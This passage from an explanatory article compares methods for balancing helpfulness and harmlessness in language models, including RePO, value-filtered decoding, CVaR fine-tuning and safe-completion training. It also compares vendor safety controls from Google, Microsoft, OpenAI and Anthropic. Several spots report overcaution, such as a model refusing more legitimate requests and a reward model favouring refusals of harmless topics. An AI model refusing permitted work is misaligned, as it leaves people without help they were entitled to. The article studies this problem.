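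Another weakness of limiting the average cost is that very safe answers can offset unsafe ones when the safe answers have negative costs, as they do in *Safe RLHF*. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe.

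The RePO method counts every negative cost as zero, so being extra safe on one prompt can't offset an unsafe response to another. The average of these adjusted costs can be zero only if every response is safe. The penalty on unsafe responses grows throughout training in proportion to the remaining excess cost, up to a maximum. The table compares the results with those of *Safe RLHF*.

| Starting model | Training | Change in helpfulness | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
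|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | none | 0 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca 7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca 7B | RePO | **+1.01** | **96%** | **72%** |
| Llama 3.2 3B | none | 0 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | **+0.16** | **91%** | **69%** |

RePO did better on every measure while still using one penalty for all prompts. The improvement came from changing what the penalty applies to. But on a different, broader set of prompts, GPT-4 judged more than a quarter of RePO's responses unsafe.

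Another way to set a limit on each response is to filter tokens as the model writes. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to predict the chance that a partly written response will end up safe. The model may then choose only tokens for which that chance is at least *c*. This holds every response to the same standard of caution, because helpfulness can't make up for a low chance of safety.

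The standard has a cost, which they bound. Suppose the model would respond safely to a prompt with probability *p* if left alone. If *p* is the same for every prompt and the predictions are exact, the filter disturbs at most this share of the responses that would have been safe anyway:

*c*/(1 − *c*) · (1 − *p*)/*p*

When *p* is 0.95, the bound is about 5% for *c* = 0.5 and 47% for *c* = 0.9. When *p* is 0.5, the bound is already 100% at *c* = 0.5, so it guarantees nothing. A strict threshold may therefore interfere with many good answers, which is easier to justify for catastrophic harms than for rude language. Even at *c* = 0.9, the guarantee allows up to a 10% chance of an unsafe response.

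### Rare and severe outcomes

Suppose one model causes a harm of 1 in every response, and another causes a harm of 100 in one response out of 100 and none in the rest. Both average 1, so a penalty on average harm would be the same for both, even though a developer who fears disasters would prefer the first model.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 1, it is the ordinary average. With α = 0.1, the harm is still 1 for the steady model but 10 for the erratic one. With α = 0.01, the erratic model's harm rises to 100, while the steady model's stays at 1. Earlier methods trained a model for one fixed α. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model that takes α as an input.

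For each prompt, training aims to maximise

η − (1/α) · average of max(η − G, 0)

where G is a response's reward after the KL penalty and η is a cutoff. At the best cutoff, this expression equals the average of the worst share α of rewards. Each training step draws a value of α, and a small network predicts the cutoff for that prompt and α. Another small network turns α into a mixture of five sets of parameter changes, which adds about 1% to the size of the model.

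A model with 70 million parameters was trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then tested at values in between. The safety test measured the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of harmlessness at the stated α. Higher scores are safer, and the standard deviations were about 0.2.

| Model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model that takes α as input | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
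| A separate model for each α | **8.58** | **8.73** | **9.10** | **9.21** |
| One model trained only at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| One model trained only at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |

The adjustable model nearly matched the separately trained models, so a single model can serve a range of risk levels. But the model trained only at 0.1 did almost as well at every level, so this test gives no reason to adjust α. The test measured only harm, so its scores would not reflect any helpfulness lost to caution. The case for adjusting α was slightly better on a task that rewarded positive film reviews, where the adjustable model scored 0.90 at α = 0.8 and the model trained at 0.1 scored 0.79, though the standard deviations were at least 0.20.

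The method also checks the responses to each prompt for bad outcomes, then averages over prompts. It would penalise a model that gives bomb instructions one time in ten when asked, but would not give extra weight to a rare prompt that produces harmful instructions every time, because all the responses to that prompt are equally bad.

α sets how much the worst cases count, but not how much help is worth a given harm, so a developer who wants to choose both needs a second number. Liu, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted procedure for choosing α. For medical, legal and emergency uses, they recommend restricting users to a tested range and logging their choices.

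### Inferring the weights from the prompt

Some researchers would rather have software choose the weights for each prompt. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Preference Orchestrator* that users often can't say how to balance honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness on a sensitive political question, for example. Their method, PRO, trains a small network to predict the weights from the prompt alone.

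PRO learns from answers that people preferred. It scores each preferred answer with every reward model and turns the scores into target weights, on the assumption that a good answer scores highest on whatever matters most for that prompt. With a scaling factor of 1, an answer that scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness gives target weights of 88% and 12%. But the zero of each reward model's scale is arbitrary, and adding 2 points to every harmlessness score would change these weights to 50% each.

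In the main test, PRO clearly beat fixed equal weights. The reward models scored instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, win rate | Arena-Hard, win rate | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights | 41.4% | 44.2% | 7.20 |
| Weights inferred by PRO | **47.3%** | **63.5%** | **7.93** |
| Ordinary PPO with one reward model | 39.5% | 55.3% | 7.81 |

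None of the four objectives was harmlessness, so the test can't show whether inferred weights balance helpfulness and harmlessness better than a single number does. Equal weights were also a weak baseline, since ordinary training with a single reward model beat them on two of the three benchmarks. Liu, Xu and colleagues did not compare PRO with the best fixed weights they could find.

In a dialogue experiment that did include harmlessness, a version of PRO scored 0.57 for harmlessness and 2.10 for helpfulness at equal weights, against 0.34 and 2.00 for Rewards-in-Context. Both models received the same weights when tested, and PRO's method selected weights only for training. Its lead is therefore evidence for better training, not for varying the weights by prompt.

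Liu, Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that inferred weights are better. It gives a lower bound on the loss from fixed weights and a smaller lower bound on the loss from inferred ones. These bounds don't show which loss is larger, just as knowing that one bill is at least $50 and another at least $10 doesn't show which is higher. The proof also assumes that each prompt has its own correct weights. If the correct weights were the same for every prompt, a developer could use them as fixed weights without any added loss.

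Inferred weights could still help when the scores are faulty. When the harmlessness model rewarded refusals to discuss yogurt, for example, a lower weight on harmlessness for that prompt would have corrected the error. A better harmlessness model would also correct it, and the developer could then keep one weight for every prompt.

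## What controls do deployed assistants offer?

Google and Microsoft let developers choose how strictly a filter blocks each of four kinds of harmful content. OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents that describe how their models should behave and set some limits that no customer can remove. Neither approach gives customers a general setting for trading helpfulness against harmlessness.

### One threshold for each kind of harm

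The table below compares the filters for Google's Gemini models with those on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The Google column draws on three undated Google guides: *Safety settings*, *Understand and configure safety settings* and *Safety and content filters*. The Azure default comes from the early 2025 version of Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, and the severity levels come from a mid-2025 Microsoft page. The rule on switching filters off, from *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, dates from 2024 and may have changed.

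| | Gemini | Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable categories | harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content | hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm |
| What the filter can block | low and above, medium and above, high only, or nothing | low and above, medium and above, or high only |
| Default | nothing, since Gemini 2.5 Flash | medium and above |
| What developers cannot change | built-in protections against severe harms, such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons | switching a filter partly or fully off requires Microsoft's approval |

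A late-2025 product page, Microsoft's *Foundry Safety*, still offered adjustable severity thresholds.

These filters either pass an answer or block it. In 2024, Google AI Studio, a website for trying out Gemini models, showed only a "No Content" message in place of a blocked answer, according to Google. That message would help the display technician with the pyrotechnics question even less than a polite refusal would.

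"High" also means different things in different services. In the basic Gemini service, it refers to the probability that content is harmful, so a filter set to "high only" could block a mild insult that is clearly harassment but allow a serious threat to which it assigns a lower probability. Azure's levels refer to severity. Google's cloud platform takes severity into account by default but lets developers use probability alone.

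With four categories and four levels each, a Gemini developer can choose among 256 combinations. A single slider that only made the filters stricter could pass through at most 13 of them: the starting setting, plus three increases for each of the four thresholds. But neither company's list of categories includes privacy, so the newsroom in the earlier example could not use these thresholds to get looser rules on personal information.

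Switching off a filter does not make the model more willing to answer. Google cites the model's own safety as the reason for the current default, and this safety is in addition to the protections that developers can't change. The thresholds can therefore make a product stricter than the model but never more permissive, and they cover only part of the trade-off.

Google has loosened these controls over time. In 2024, AI Studio had a slider for each category, but developers could not turn the filters off. A later Google guide listed an "off" option, though the default still blocked content with a medium or higher probability of being unsafe. With newer models, "off" became the default. The only option still restricted is one that blocks nothing but returns the filter's scores. Google says some customers may request it and use the scores to enforce their own rules.

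### Permissions instead of numbers

OpenAI's main control is a ranking of instructions. Its *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) gives each rule a level of authority that determines who can override it. In the spec, a "developer" is what this reference calls an operator, a business that builds on the model.

| Level | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | nobody | no detailed steps for making weapons |
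| System | OpenAI | no erotica or extreme gore, except where the context makes it appropriate |
| Developer | OpenAI or the developer | a business's own instructions for its product |
| User | the developer or the user, by asking explicitly | no gratuitous insults, unless a user asks for a roast |
| Guideline | the developer or the user, even by implication | no swearing, unless a user asks for a realistic pirate |

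Customers therefore adjust behaviour in words, one rule at a time, and how far they can go depends on the rule. The newsroom would again not get what it wants, because OpenAI's privacy rule is at root level, and in its examples the assistant refuses to give out home addresses or a mayor's personal phone number. The crime novelists would do better, because the rule on gore is at system level and makes an exception for artistic work.

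The wording of a request also affects whether an assistant helps, as a setting might. The assistant should refuse a user who asks for help building a spherical bomb and wants its volume to buy enough explosives. It should answer a user who asks only for the volume of a spherical bomb with the same radius, because that is a geometry question. In unclear cases, the assistant should normally assume good intentions, and it should not ask about intent to decide whether to refuse.

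In December 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* introduced separate, stricter principles for users aged 13 to 17. A teenager and an adult can therefore get different answers without either changing a setting.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI replaced the 2025 version of its Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganises the guidance around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. These values are not adjustable settings. OpenAI still sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar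 in philosophy and practice. The levels in the table are therefore probably still a good guide, though individual rules may have moved.

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. Its constitution, which it published in January 2026 and also uses in training, strongly emphasises helpfulness but includes a few "hard constraints". One is never to give meaningful assistance with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic says that fixed rules are more predictable and easier to test, but can work badly in unforeseen situations. It therefore keeps them for especially high-stakes behaviour, where the aim is to rule out harms that no amount of helpfulness could justify. For everything else, the model is supposed to weigh the considerations in each case.

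All of this describes intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 25, 2026) that its production models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind a new rule, and a model can learn to give the right answers in training for reasons that do not carry over to other situations. A written permission to adjust a model's behaviour is therefore weaker evidence that the control works than a measured change in that behaviour.

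### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI has also changed how it trains models to handle requests that could be harmless or dangerous. Refusal training taught the model to decide whether a request was acceptable, then comply or refuse. Safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced with GPT-5, makes the reward depend on whether the answer is safe.

The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples in which a reasoning model consults OpenAI's safety policy and chooses between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal with an explanation and alternatives. The second stage is reinforcement learning with the multiplied reward described earlier. The helpfulness score counts both doing the task and helping indirectly, for instance by suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal. If a full answer would score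 badly on safety, the model can still get a good reward through indirect help.

OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to match. The old policy had the model refuse requests that came too close to seeking advice on wrongdoing. Under the new one, the response depends on whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods, but not with instructions.

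To isolate the effect of the training method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models with a setup similar to that of o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. The only difference was that one had refusal training and the other had safe-completion training. They also compared two products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. In the main test, each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT four times each, and a reasoning model graded the answers.

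In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's intent was ambiguous and left safety about the same on benign and malicious requests. Helpfulness rose for all three kinds of request, and by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4 for malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones, and it was also more helpful.

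Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. The last two columns show how often each model gave the more helpful answer; the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Comparison | Safe: refusal training | Safe: safe-completion | More helpful: refusal training | More helpful: safe-completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | **90%** | 30% | **53%** |
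| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | **90%** | 32% | **56%** |

Safe-completion training raised both safety and helpfulness, so it improved the trade-off instead of exchanging one for the other, at least relative to the refusal-trained model. It probably did this by making answers other than full compliance or refusal common.

The human comparison is more convincing than the automatic one because reviewers compared every pair of answers, safe or not, while the automatic comparison scored helpfulness only for safe answers. For example, a refusal-trained model might answer five of ten ambiguous requests fully but unsafely and refuse the other five, while a safe-completion model gives ten safe, partial answers that each score 3. The first model would average 1, because only its refusals, which score 1 each, would count. If its unsafe answers also counted, at 4 each, its average would be 2.5, and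 the gap between the models would shrink from 2 points to 0.5.

The large gain on malicious requests also depends on how helpfulness is scored. A bare refusal scores 1, a refusal that educates the user about safety scores 2, and one that offers useful alternatives can score 3. A model could therefore gain a point or more without changing which requests it refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model's refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives while trying not to change which requests the model refuses.

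The controlled pair does show what looks like a trade-off on malicious requests for illicit help, where safe-completion training made answers more helpful but slightly less safe. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe. Failures did become milder on 620 prompts related to biological risks, where 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. On the same prompts, the controlled models were equally safe, and safe-completion training raised helpfulness by about half a point.

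Each model has only one balance, so the experiment shows that a better balance was available but not how many adjustable numbers would be needed to reach all the good ones.

### Comparing one model with the next

If harmful compliance and mistaken refusals both fall from one model to the next, the newer model has a better trade-off. The change from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking fits that pattern, though Yuan and colleagues measured how helpful the models were on benign requests, not how often they refused them. As the opening section described, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused more malicious requests than its predecessor but also more legitimate ones, while Claude Opus 5 did well on both measures. The Sonnet result came from cybersecurity tests in a coding tool and the Opus result from broader tests, so the two can't be plotted on the same curve.

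Changing the test prompts can make an unchanged model look better or worse. In the earlier signal-detection example, benign and harmful requests had average scores of 0 and 2, and the model refused 16% and 84% of them. If the developer switched to trickier prompts, with averages of 0.5 and 1.5, the same model would refuse 31% of the benign requests and 69% of the harmful ones. Anyone comparing the two sets of results would conclude that the model had become worse at both answering benign requests and refusing harmful ones. Developers have a good reason to switch, because a test that every model passes can't show whether a new model is better. But to compare the new model with the old one, they need to run both on the new prompts.

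Changing the rules causes a similar problem. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of tests for how well its models follow the Model Spec and reported that newer models do better. The company believes most of the improvement is real but acknowledges that judging older models by newer policies has a small effect. An older model could lose points for breaking a rule that did not exist when OpenAI trained it.

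### Why there is no general safety slider

The four thresholds are weak evidence that harmlessness has four dimensions, because Google and Microsoft divide harm differently. Both have categories for hate and sexual content, but Google's other two are harassment and dangerous content, while Microsoft's are violence and self-harm. If the categories came from the structure of the trade-off, the two lists would probably match more closely. The categories may owe more to the companies' moderation policies or to the classifiers they had available.

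Engineering convenience is another likely reason. A developer can change the threshold on a separate filter without any retraining and without affecting how the model writes. A slider inside the model would need something like the preference-conditioned training described earlier, which researchers have mostly tested on much smaller models.

Law and reputation matter too. One of OpenAI's three goals in the 2025 Model Spec is to protect its "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm, and customers can't override the Spec's rule on obeying local law. Microsoft requires customers to get approval before they turn off a filter, which affects who may have a control but has no bearing on how many controls there should be.

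Customer demand is better evidence that people want to adjust harms separately. After OpenAI released the first Model Spec in 2024, many users and developers supported a "grown-up mode", and OpenAI began exploring ways to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings. It planned to keep a strict ban on sexual deepfakes. Google gives the example of a video game whose dialogue may need more dangerous content than usual. In both cases the customer wants to relax one kind of restriction, not make the model less careful about everything. But the companies chose these examples, which don't show how common such requests are.

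OpenAI also argues against reducing its rules to an instruction such as "be helpful and safe", because what those words require depends on context and contested values, and greater intelligence would not settle which trade-offs to make. Written rules let people outside the company see a particular boundary and argue about it. This argument for public, specific rules would hold even if adjusting one number could produce every good balance.

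A company could combine fixed limits with a slider. For example, it could keep its ban on help with weapons and let customers adjust a single number within the remaining range, just as OpenAI lets them override lower-level rules but not root-level ones. So the lack of such a slider is at least partly a policy choice.

The settings customers choose would be more informative than the settings they are offered. A single slider would serve Gemini developers almost as well if nearly all of those who changed the thresholds moved all four together, but not if many set hate speech to strict and dangerous content to lenient while others did the reverse. The count would have to exclude developers who never changed the defaults, since they may not have looked at the settings.
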